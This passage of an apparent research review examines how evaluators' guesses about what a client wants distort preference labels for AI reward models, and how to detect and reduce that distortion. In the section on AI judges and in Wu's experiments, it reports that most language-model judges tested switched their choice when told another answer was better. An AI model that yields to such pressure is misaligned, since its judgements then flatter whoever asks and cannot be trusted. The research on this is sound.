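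Neither headline figure is a firm estimate of how often evaluators contradict themselves. When Ghafouri and colleagues applied the same similarity threshold to a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, about 55 per cent were inconsistent, compared with 20 per cent before. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these differed in substance. In one pair, the first prompt was about winning the trust of children under 12 and the second was about winning the trust of teenagers, so an evaluator may be right to score them differently.

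The other three pairs are more informative because each contained one request worded in two ways. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of the 281 comparisons. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

Two of these pairs also show why instability and shared distortion need separate measures. For the reactor pair, 24 per cent of evaluators changed their score by more than 30 points, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent changed their score by that much, but the averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3). Individual judgement was about equally unstable in both pairs. The changes cancelled out for the software prompts, but the reactor wording shifted many evaluators' scores in the same direction.

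### Forty-four repeated answers

Differences in scores between similar prompts could reflect differences in the prompts themselves, so Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had scored an identical answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted the cases by what seemed to have gone wrong.

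| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no real preference | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| The person formed a preference on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| The measurement failed | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| The person had a real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

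These cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected only repeated answers whose scores were at least 15 points apart. They acknowledge that their classification is also an interpretation. It depended partly on whether they thought anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up in the first category. The person who gave "Hello" three scores may have had no preference, but she may also have been using the slider differently by the third conversation.

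For a labelling project, the 14 preferences formed on the spot matter more than the greetings. The reply about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive, and an evaluator without a firm preference is easily swayed by a hint that the client dislikes evasive answers. Unstable items are therefore a good place to look for demand effects, although instability alone isn't evidence of one.

### When filtering flips the majority

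Ghafouri and colleagues also asked what happens when a project removes its less consistent evaluators. They used a different measure of consistency here. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the variation in each person's scores within a theme to the variation in a random selection of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the evaluators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

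The result came from simulated panels of five evaluators, whose verdict depended on which side of 50 most of their scores fell. An appendix reports that verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of evaluators, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6 per cent. Removing a random half of the evaluators would also flip some close verdicts, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the figure is due to consistency.

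A larger problem is that the measure favors evaluators who give similar scores within a theme. An evaluator who scores every prompt about self-harm near 100 counts as consistent, while one who gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods counts as inconsistent, although she may have read more carefully. If a guideline had hinted that the client wants strict ratings, the evaluators who followed the hint most uniformly would pass the filter, and the filtered labels would be more distorted than the originals.

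Ghafouri and colleagues consider it an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits explained almost nothing about who was inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring people with particular traits.

### Why a steady demand effect passes

Showing an evaluator the same pair twice under the same instructions can't reveal a demand effect, because the cue is present both times.

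Suppose an evaluator weakly prefers the cautious answer and would choose it 60 times in 100. If she labels the same comparison twice and her choices are independent, they match 52 per cent of the time, by the same formula as agreement between two people. If she concludes that the client wants caution and starts choosing the cautious answer 95 times in 100, her choices match about 90 per cent of the time. Her labels are then more consistent because she is reporting what she thinks the client wants instead of her own view.

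Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for a valid label but not sufficient. Their example is an evaluator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the project meant something else. A low match rate also has more than one possible explanation, since tiredness, inattention or a real change of mind would all produce one.

Repeated items are still cheap enough to be worth including. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. On 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. If someone gives the same label on 16 of them, their true rate of consistency could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 95 per cent. Repeats are therefore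 better for judging a whole batch of labels than for deciding whom to remove.

### Swapped choices that few people mentioned

A developer might also ask evaluators to confirm their old labels. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that this would be a weak check. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

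Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. One of Wu's participants chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

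The experiment measures whether people object to a false record of what they chose, so the 9 per cent is not an error rate for preference labels. The swap came after the choice and didn't alter the label, and ordinary projects don't secretly swap answers. Participants' original choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, which is more direct evidence that many of these pairs were closely matched or that tastes differed.

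Developers might instead ask an AI judge to check old labels. Wu had fifteen language models, none of them a leading model today, choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time. In a different condition, the experimenter reported the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid data for this condition, the median model switched to the other answer 91 per cent of the time. An AI judge that checks old labels should therefore not see the human label or any sign of which answer the developer prefers.

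### Did participants notice and keep quiet?

Wu claims that demand characteristics can't explain the missed swaps, because an earlier experiment found equal rates of choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic adults. If autistic people are less susceptible to social demands, and demand caused the effect, they should have objected more often. But that study had only 37 participants, who chose between faces, and could easily have missed a difference. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* offers Wu's claim some further support, since an exploratory test found no link between choice blindness and a tendency to follow social demands.

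However, more direct evidence suggests that people notice some swaps they don't report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) measured the pupils of people who were shown a rejected picture as though they had chosen it. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant said anything. Afterwards, participants reported noticing swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the swap but hesitate to report it, for social or other reasons. The experiments had 64 participants in all, and some comparisons between types of trial had far fewer.

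Social cues also change how often people report a mismatch. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, gave participants signs that the experimenter was competent or incompetent. Participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. People who trust the system apparently either assume they made the mistake themselves or don't want to blame the system for it.

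Wu's own data leave the same possibility open. In 69 of the 200 swaps, participants didn't object, but their justification fitted the answer they had originally chosen rather than the one on the screen. If all of them had noticed the exchange, the detection rate would be 44 per cent instead of 9. But they had just made their choice and may have typed their reasons without rereading the page. After the task, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine described it although they had never objected to a swap.

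The claim that demand can't explain the result is therefore too strong. Some participants probably noticed and kept quiet, and the experiment can't show how many. Wu replies that this doesn't matter for training, because someone who objects silently leaves the same record as someone who noticed nothing. But it does matter for checking a project, because evaluators who keep quiet out of deference may press a button marked "This isn't what I chose" if the screen offers one, while those who haven't noticed won't.

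### Why reward-model accuracy barely moves

A developer could also look for problems in the reward model, usually by testing how often it scores the evaluators' preferred answer higher. Wu tested how sensitive this measure is by reversing a random share of about 160,000 training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. The accuracy of the smaller of two reward models fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of the training labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30 per cent were reversed.

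The average margin, the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved in a model with 86 million parameters when 16 per cent of the labels were wrong, and in one with 2 billion when 33 per cent were wrong.

Random label errors can shrink the score difference between two answers without changing accuracy, which depends only on which score is higher. Suppose 80 per cent of evaluators prefer answer A, and random errors reverse 10 per cent of all labels. The share of labels favouring A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The score difference that fits this share falls by about a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still has the higher score.

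A demand effect favours a particular feature and usually affects the test labels too, so accuracy may not fall at all. Random reversals therefore imitate it poorly. In another of Wu's tests, reversing the 30 per cent of labels with the smallest margins almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest margins left it largely intact. Reversing the small-margin labels is somewhat closer to a demand effect because cues also act mainly on close pairs, but a hint would change only some of those labels, and Wu reversed all of them.

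Reward scores can rise even when the labels are bad, so rising scores aren't reassuring either. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had reward models pick the best. One model was trained with half its labels reversed, and its picks scored no better than random answers when rated by the model trained on the original labels. Its own scores for those picks still rose as it had more candidates to choose from.

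Wu detected the 10 per cent corruption with statistical tests that compared several corrupted models with several clean ones. Ordinary projects have no clean model for comparison, but a developer with a few thousand labels from before a suspicious instruction appeared can at least compare them with later labels.

### Before and after an instruction change

Suppose a project added the sentence "The client is particularly worried about unsafe advice" on 1 June, and the share of cautious choices rose from 41 per cent in May to 52 per cent in June. The added sentence is an obvious possible cause, but the prompts may have become more medical, a new model may have started writing better cautious answers, or the vendor may have hired new people. The analyst should first compare May and June choices made by the same evaluators, on similar prompts and with answers from the same models. Kopteva and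 Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat a drift as weak evidence if it disappears after such adjustments.

Comparison with a second vendor that kept the old instructions until July would also help. If that vendor's share rose from 42 to 46 per cent over the same weeks, 4 of the 11 points probably have some other cause, which leaves about 7 that could be due to the new sentence. This assumes that both vendors' shares would have changed by the same amount without the new sentence, which is more plausible if they had moved together for months beforehand.

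Repeated items are most useful when evaluators judged them once before the instructions changed and once after. Suppose evaluators judged 200 pairs both times, and 30 choices moved to the cautious answer while 10 moved away from it. If judgement were merely unstable, about as many would have moved in each direction. An imbalance this large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 1,000 if the choices were independent, and more often if a few people made most of them. The main alternative explanation is experience, because everyone had done more of the work by the second time. Items repeated over the same length of time without a change of instructions would show how much experience alone affects choices.

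Even when the sentence clearly caused the shift, the developer may have intended it. Pairs to which the instruction doesn't apply can help show whether the shift went further than the developer intended. If evaluators also become more cautious about cover letters, for example, they have probably drawn a wider conclusion about what the client likes.

### Recognisable and hidden reference questions

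Evaluators who adapt their choices to please the scorer should do so most when they know a question is scored. Some reference questions are easy to recognise, for instance because they appeared in the training session, while others look like ordinary work. If evaluators match the official answer on 90 per cent of the recognisable questions but only 75 per cent of the hidden ones, knowing they were being scored has apparently changed their behaviour.

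Another possible explanation is that people read more carefully when they spot a test. The recognisable questions may also be easier. Checking whether people's choices lean towards critical or warm answers helps to distinguish careful reading from guessing what the client wants. In the invented figures below, the official answer is the critical one in half the questions and the warm one in the other half.

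| Questions | Match when the critical answer is official | Match when the warm answer is official |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 75% | 75% |
| Recognisable, if people read more carefully | 90% | 90% |
| Recognisable, if people guess that the client wants criticism | 90% | 60% |

Many projects can't make this comparison because all their reference questions reward the same kind of answer. Evaluators who have seen a question before, or who share answers in a group chat, can also match the official answer without guessing what the client wants, so first encounters with a question are more informative than later ones. The developer should also ask a few evaluators who have finished the job to pick the hidden questions out of a mixed batch, to check whether evaluators can recognize them.

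### Early and late work

If evaluators gradually learn what the client likes, their later labels should favour it more than their early ones do, especially after feedback. This explanation fits well if evaluators make more cautious choices after each round of scores, including on questions of taste.

Comparing averages over time can mislead because the workforce changes. Suppose 100 evaluators start with an average of 50 per cent cautious choices, and the project removes 20 of them, who averaged 20 per cent, for low agreement. The remaining 80 average 57.5 per cent, so the share rises by 7.5 points although nobody changed a judgement. The analyst therefore has to follow the same people throughout, and even those who stayed may differ from those who left.

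Timestamps can help to rule out tiredness, another possible cause. If cautious choices increase over a four-hour session and fall back the next morning, fatigue is a better explanation than learning about the client. If they increase from week to week and don't fall back after a weekend, evaluators have learned something lasting, but they may have learned to apply the guideline better. Cases where a difficult rule favours a direct answer can help to show whether they have. An evaluator who has understood the rule should choose the direct answer, while one who has only learned that caution scores well will keep choosing the cautious one.

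## Reducing the distortion

Keeping a demand effect out of new labels is usually easier than removing it from old ones. The cheapest remedies give evaluators fewer clues about what the project wants, and can be applied before it buys any labels. Others reduce what evaluators gain by guessing, or correct the labels afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, games and usability studies, because hardly anyone has tested these remedies on preference labels.

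### Giving evaluators less to guess from

The developer should first check the instructions given to evaluators. If they mention that the client is worried about unsafe advice, and the developer wants this worry to affect the labels, the developer should replace the remark with a rule such as "Prefer an answer that states the maximum dose". Evaluators can apply the rule without guessing how far the worry extends. If the developer doesn't want the worry to affect the labels, the developer should delete the remark. The developer should also check the worked examples. If the cautious answer wins in three of six examples and loses in the other three, evaluators can't infer much about caution from them.

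Neutral instructions still need to be specific, and they need testing because rewording one question in the driving game shifted labels in an unintended direction.

A "no preference" button lets evaluators avoid guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which answers shifted dramatically once people could reply that they didn't know. Ties can still be used in training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, count a tie as half a choice for each option, which pulls the two scores together. However, some people will press the button to avoid reading.

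Evaluators should not see which model or company produced an answer. The choices of the drivers in Bangalore showed how strongly such knowledge can sway people. Hiding the source takes little effort and removes that cue, unless the style of the answers gives it away. A client's new model may use more headings than its rival, or open with a familiar phrase. The project can strip the formatting from both answers, but this removes part of what evaluators should judge, since real users will see it. To check whether the style reveals the source, the project can ask a few evaluators to guess which answer comes from the client's model. Over 400 guesses, a success rate of 60 per cent would be well above chance.

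Random order supports this kind of blinding. *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (2023) describes a project that showed three or four texts from different models on one page and shuffled them so that evaluators couldn't identify a model by its position. The project is an example of good practice but doesn't test it, since no group saw the texts unshuffled. Shuffling also cancels out any preference for one side of the screen. If 60 per cent of evaluators prefer answer A and being on the left adds 5 points, A receives 65 per cent on the left and 55 per cent on the right, which average to the correct 60 per cent.

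Evaluators can also infer less about the project's purpose when the software scatters comparisons of praise with criticism among questions about recipes and spreadsheets. But constantly changing subject slows evaluators down, especially specialists.

### Changing who asks and who scores

An independent firm can recruit the evaluators and collect the labels without naming the developer. The evaluators then have less reason to be polite to the developer or loyal to its product. They may still want to please the firm, and they still see any hints in the guideline. Nobody seems to have compared labels collected by a developer with labels collected by an outsider, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The developer pays a fee and corrects misunderstandings more slowly. If the pairs come from real conversations, the developer also has to share those conversations with the firm.

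For ratings in a product, the developer can also ask for them later. Later ratings reflect how the advice turned out, as in the simulated shop, but fewer people reply. The developer needn't delay every rating, because a few hundred later ratings from randomly chosen users are enough to show whether a version of the assistant keeps its lead once people have used its advice.

Professional evaluators have a stronger reason to guess what the developer wants if their labels affect their pay. The developer can weaken that reason by having one team score the evaluators and another read the labels. The scoring team receives only the evaluators' answers to reference questions that have a clear correct answer, such as pairs in which one response contains a plain factual error. It returns the code numbers of the evaluators who passed. The training team receives the labels and the code numbers, but no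 names or pay records.

An evaluator who trusts this arrangement has no financial reason to hide her taste, though she may still want to help. The developer therefore has to explain the arrangement to her and keep to it. Reviewers can no longer correct her labels on matters of taste, so a misreading of the guideline may last longer. The project can address common misreadings by sending a clarification to all evaluators.

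Weaker scoring may also lead to less careful work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* uses a simple model in which an evaluator either judges a pair properly or picks at random. If she judges properly a share $\theta$ of the time, and a share $p$ of careful people would choose A, then

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = 0.5 + \theta\,(p - 0.5).$$

Suppose that looser monitoring lowers $\theta$ from 0.95 to 0.8. A true share of 60 per cent then appears as 58 per cent instead of 59.5. Because the observed share is closer to an even split, the developer needs about 40 per cent more labels to measure the difference equally well. If stricter monitoring instead makes evaluators guess what the developer wants, and this raises a true share of 45 per cent to 55, collecting more labels will not correct the reversed majority.

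A little carelessness is better than a shared guess only if the errors are random, and they aren't always. Hosking and colleagues found that evaluators who skim tend to miss false claims in confident answers, so their labels may also shift together. A project should therefore keep scoring evaluators on facts, where mistakes are clear, and stop scoring them on taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats an ideal label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If the population splits 60 to 40, a perfectly careful evaluator can disagree with the majority, and scoring her on agreement would penalise her.

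### Paying for truth without an answer key

Questions of taste have no reference answer to reward. Economists have designed payment rules for such questions, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 of them. The simplest rewards people for giving the same answer. Like any agreement bonus, it encourages them to give the answer they expect from others. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture writes only "lynx", because she expects others to write that.

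Peer prediction rules also compare people's reports with each other, but more carefully. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents one for pairwise comparisons. An evaluator chooses between answers A and B. One colleague compares a third answer, C, with B, and another compares C with A. The evaluator earns 2 cents if the colleagues' choices rank her preferred answer above C and C above the answer she rejected. She loses 2 cents if their choices give the opposite ranking. Otherwise, her pay doesn't change.

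The rule works because her opinion is evidence about other people's. If she prefers A to B, then A is probably strong and B is probably weak, so C has a better chance of beating B than of beating A. Suppose she thinks C has a 60 per cent chance of beating B and a 40 per cent chance of beating A. On average, she earns 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 cents if she reports A and loses the same amount if she reports B. People who click at random earn nothing on average.

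However, the rule gives little protection against a shared cue. If everybody picks the more cautious answer, they all earn 2 cents whenever C falls between the other two answers in caution. With three answers in random order this happens a third of the time, so guessing what the client wants pays 0.67 cents on average, more than honesty does in this example. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty pays best only among strategies in which everyone treats their own opinion in the same way, and always picking the more cautious answer isn't one of those. They also assume that people are broadly alike, and warn that the method may fail where tastes are polarised.

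A newer rule, proposed by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, has a similar limit. It pays people simply for agreeing on each pair. They prove that this rewards honesty if each person expects a colleague to be more likely to agree with her than to disagree, whatever she has noticed. An evaluator who dislikes flattery and knows that most people enjoy it doesn't meet this condition. Their proof that honesty pays best also assumes that people don't coordinate on an outside ordering of the items, but a hint about caution supplies such an ordering.

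The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, handles minority opinions better. Each evaluator gives her choice and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. Her choice then scores

$$\log\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people chose it. The full method also rewards accurate predictions.

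Suppose that evaluators who prefer the cautious answer to the painkiller question believe that 40 per cent of people share their preference, while those who prefer the direct answer believe that only 20 per cent of people prefer the cautious one. If each group knows how the other thinks, they expect the following scores.

| Evaluator's real preference | Answer reported | Share she expects | Average prediction she expects | Score she expects |
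|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 40% | 26% | 0.42 |
| Cautious | Direct | 60% | 71% | −0.17 |
| Direct | Cautious | 20% | 23% | −0.14 |
| Direct | Direct | 80% | 76% | 0.06 |

Both evaluators do best by telling the truth, even though the first knows she is in the minority. The example depends on people treating their own taste as a sign of what others like. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites a great deal of evidence that they do.

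Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Participants who were told that the scoring method rewards honesty, and that the top third of scorers would earn $25, claimed to know fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. This held even when they also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In another experiment, participants who were paid by score but not told how the scoring worked claimed to know fewer invented items as the survey went on, apparently because they learned from their scores.

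Larger tests suggest that Bayesian truth serum works mostly because people are told that their honesty is being measured. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked nearly 4,000 people to flip coins in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Tails made up 43 per cent of the reports without Bayesian truth serum and 47 per cent with it, against 50 per cent expected from honest reporting. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people their scores produced no significant gain in honesty over telling them that an algorithm was measuring it.

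Lehmann calls such an announcement the "intimidation method" and says it works whether or not any scoring takes place. He finds that it fairly reliably makes answers more accurate, while the evidence for the payment rules is sparse and weak. In a test of peer prediction that he describes, players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and players paid a flat fee were more truthful. The test favoured the flat fee, however, because telling the truth took no effort.

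The closest practical use to preference labelling is probably in market research. Radas and Prelec (2021), in *Predicted preference conjoint analysis*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two streaming sticks, fitness trackers or smartwatches, and promised a bonus to the quarter of participants with the best truth-serum scores. Everyone was promised the same bonus, so the study can't show how the promise changed their choices. Nobody seems to have paid evaluators of AI answers by either method and measured the effect. Asking an evaluator to predict other people's choices also makes her think about what is popular, which is a drawback if the project wants her own taste.

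### Hiding individual choices with a coin

An evaluator may hide her view because she doesn't want anyone to trace it to her. Stanley Warner proposed randomised response for such cases in 1965. In one version, she reports her true choice with probability 0.75 and the opposite choice otherwise. Only she knows which one she reported, so a label favouring a blunt answer doesn't prove that she preferred it.

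The developer can still work out the overall share. If a share $\pi$ of evaluators really prefer answer A, the share of labels for A will be

$$0.75\,\pi + 0.25\,(1 - \pi) = 0.25 + 0.5\,\pi.$$

An observed share of 55 per cent implies a true share of (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 60 per cent. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every chance error, which quadruples the variance. With $n$ labels the variance is 4 × 0.55 × 0.45 / $n$ = 0.99/$n$, about 4.1 times the variance for direct answers, which is 0.6 × 0.4 / $n$ = 0.24/$n$. To measure the share to within 3 points, the developer needs about 4,200 labels instead of about 1,000.

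Computer scientists have adapted reward models to deliberately randomised labels. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) both set the probability of a true report at $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1. The developer has to include this probability in the training formula. Without that correction, at a probability of 0.75, a 60 per cent preference looks like 55 per cent, and the difference between the two responses' reward scores shrinks by about half.

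Methods that randomly change labels are meant to protect data, and it isn't clear that they make evaluators more candid. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), for example, the software changes the labels only after everyone has responded and it has combined their answers. Randomization can reassure an evaluator only if she knows about it before she answers.

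Even randomised response may not make answers more honest. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, gave 6,505 people on Mechanical Turk the chance to cheat at dice for $2 and then asked whether they had. Two versions of randomised response produced no more honest answers than a direct question. A third reduced false denials but made more people who hadn't cheated appear to have done so. Some participants may have misunderstood the procedure or not trusted it.

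Preference labelling adds another difficulty, because each evaluator gives many labels. If she always prefers the cautious answer, about 75 of her 100 reports will favour it, which reveals her preference. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that randomised response is unsuitable when people contribute a lot of data, because protecting each person then requires too much noise. Randomised response also doesn't correct for an evaluator who, wanting to help, sincerely reports what she thinks the client wants, because the formula recovers her guess. For most projects, removing names from the labels is simpler and requires no extra labels.

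### Fitting the cue as a separate term

Some cues can't be removed in time. For example, a developer may already have thousands of labels from evaluators who read that the client worries about unsafe advice. If the developer randomly shows that sentence to some new evaluators and withholds it from others, it can estimate how much the sentence shifts the labels and subtract that shift from the earlier results.

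Let $c$ be 1 for a label from someone who read the sentence and 0 for a label from someone who didn't. As before, $s$ is an answer's score without the shift, and $x$ is 1 for a cautious answer and 0 for any other. The model is

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ chosen})}{P(B \text{ chosen})} = (s_A - s_B) + \delta\,c\,(x_A - x_B).$$

The model can separate $\delta$ from quality when it is trained on both kinds of label. In the painkiller example, 40 per cent of evaluators chose the cautious answer A without the hint and 60 per cent with it, so $\delta$ is 0.81 and $s_A - s_B$ is −0.405. When the reward model later scores the assistant's answers, the developer sets $c$ to 0, so only $s$ remains and the direct answer gets the higher reward.

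Market researchers routinely break choices down this way. Radas and Prelec model the appeal of a streaming stick as a sum of terms for its price, resolution and other features, and put the difference in appeal between two products into the same logistic formula. No published reward model seems to include a term for a cue, so the method remains untested for text.

The simplest alternative is to discard every label with $c = 1$. Keeping them saves money only if the shift is similar from pair to pair. Suppose the sentence shifts medical answers by 1.2 and all others by 0.4, and the two kinds are equally common. A single $\delta$ of about 0.8 then leaves a third of the distortion in the medical answers and overcorrects the others, making them too bold. The developer can estimate a separate shift for each kind of prompt, but needs enough labels collected without the sentence for each kind.

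The correction assumes that evaluators who didn't read the sentence give the target judgement, and no calculation with these labels can confirm that. If the recruitment notice also mentioned safety, it may have raised the share from 30 to 40 per cent before anyone opened the instructions, and the correction would give 40 per cent as the true share. The assumption also fails if the developer wants extra caution, because the labels with the sentence are then closer to the target. The developer therefore has to choose the target before deciding which condition matches it.

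### Telling evaluators enough

Evaluators who don't know what a project is for can't adapt their labels to its purpose, but they have a right to know what they are agreeing to. Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires anyone who collects personal data to tell people what it will be used for, and Article 5 restricts later use for other purposes. These rules generally cover labels that the developer can link to a person, even through a code number. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires labour platforms to inform workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them. Secretly scoring evaluators is therefore a legal risk as well as an ethical problem. Online marketplaces for this work also have their own terms on deception and refusing payment, which developers should check before they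 settle a project's design.

False reassurance is also a form of deception. Lehmann objects to telling people that honesty will maximise their reward, because this is true only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. He adds that people who find this out may stop trusting instructions, which would also harm later projects.

The developer can withhold a hypothesis without lying about the purpose. The consent form could say: "You'll compare answers from AI assistants. We may use your choices to train an AI. People in this project receive slightly different instructions, and we'll explain the differences when you've finished." Evaluators would then know how their choices may be used and that they're in an experiment, but not that the experiment is about caution. Some will look for the difference, but since everyone reads the same form, this is equally likely in both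 groups. Knowing about the training may still change all the labels, as it changed behaviour in the ultimatum game, and the developer can't prevent this while obtaining honest consent. The best response is to choose a target that this knowledge doesn't distort, such as how an assistant should treat its users.

### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge has no wages to protect and is easier to test than a person. The developer can show it the same pair of responses twice, once with a sentence about unsafe advice and once without, each time in a new conversation. Any consistent difference in its judgments comes from the sentence. A human evaluator would remember the pair and might notice the change.

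AI judges were already promising for simpler work when Thomas and Craswell (2023) wrote *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. They used a model to label whether web pages were relevant to a search, choosing the model and its instructions by how well the labels matched careful feedback from real searchers. The labels were as accurate as those of hired evaluators. But simple paraphrases of the instructions changed the results unpredictably, and Thomas and Craswell concluded that good human labels were still necessary.

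AI judges have the same weakness, so using them is a poor way to avoid demand effects. Wu found that a remark about which answer is better can change the choice of most of the models he tested. A model that learned to judge from distorted labels may also repeat the distortion. Collecting more labels from one judge doesn't average out an error that affects many pairs, because 10,000 labels from the same judge are closer to one evaluator's opinion than to a poll of thousands.

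Training can make a model less easily swayed. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied the Bayesian truth serum to a model's answers. The model answered each true-or-false question several times and predicted how often each answer would appear, and training rewarded the answers that were more common than predicted. Under pressure from a user, the trained model changed 4 per cent of its answers, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The experiment tested factual answers, not comparisons. The method also rewards the model's existing judgements, so a judge that had learned to overvalue caution might become harder to sway from that bias.

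AI judges are most useful where a person or a program can check their judgments, for instance in catching factual errors before evaluators see a pair of responses. For tone and tact, the developer still needs labels from people who worked under neutral instructions, if only to find out whether the AI judge's choices match theirs.

### A protocol for 10,000 labels

A hypothetical developer wants evaluators' own views on an assistant's answers and can pay for 10,000 labels. It is unsure whether to keep the sentence about unsafe advice. It hires 200 people through an outside firm, and each gives 50 labels.

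| Part of the work | Labels per person | Total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 32 | 6,400 | 5,120 for training, 1,280 for testing |
| Reference questions | 5 | 1,000 | Scoring evaluators |
| Repeated pairs | 3 | 600 | Measuring how stable the labels are |
| Pairs with a hint | 10 | 2,000 | Estimating how far evaluators follow a wish |

The software randomly assigns 100 people to instructions with the sentence being tested and 100 to instructions with a neutral sentence of the same length. The ordinary work consists of 1,600 pairs of answers. In each group, two people judge every pair, one with answer A on the left and the other with answer A on the right. Nobody sees which model wrote an answer, and the pairs appear in random order.

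If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, this design has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 5.6 points. The developer writes down beforehand how large a shift it would worry about.

The outside firm marks the reference questions, all of which have a clear right answer. The cautious answer is right in about half of them and the direct answer in the rest. Evaluators learn that only questions with a clear right answer affect their pay. If the pass mark is four out of five, 98 in 100 people who are right 95 per cent of the time would pass, but so would 19 in 100 who click at random. The firm should therefore also set a longer test before hiring anyone. The training data excludes labels from people who fail, but the comparison between the two groups includes everybody, so that the exclusions can't create a difference between them.

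Each person judges three pairs a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. The 600 repeats measure the stability of the whole batch to within about 3 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend using equivalent items in different words, so a later batch could reword the prompts in some repeated pairs.

After the fortieth label, evaluators are asked what they think the project is meant to find out. This question comes before they read a hint, because the hint gives the purpose away. The hint tells half of each group that the researchers expect more cautious choices than usual, and the other half that the researchers expect fewer. The gap between the two halves' choices measures, to within about 5 points, how readily these evaluators follow what they think the researchers want.

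The developer sets aside all 1,280 labels for 320 of the 1,600 pairs and uses the half from the neutral group as the test. The developer also keeps the labels with hints, the repeats and the reference questions out of the training data. After the evaluators finish, they learn which sentence varied.

Suppose the cautious answer wins 54 per cent of choices with the sentence and 46 per cent without it. The 95 per cent interval for the shift runs from about 4 to 12 points, so the sentence has an effect, and the developer removes it from the next version of the instructions. To decide how to use the labels already collected, the developer trains two reward models. One uses all 5,120 training labels and a separate term for the sentence, while the other uses only the 2,560 neutral ones. Both then predict the 640 neutral test labels. The developer compares their average penalty rather than their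 accuracy, which this kind of distortion hardly changes. If the model trained on all the labels does worse, the shift probably varied too much between pairs for one term to capture it, and the developer should discard the labels from people who read the sentence.

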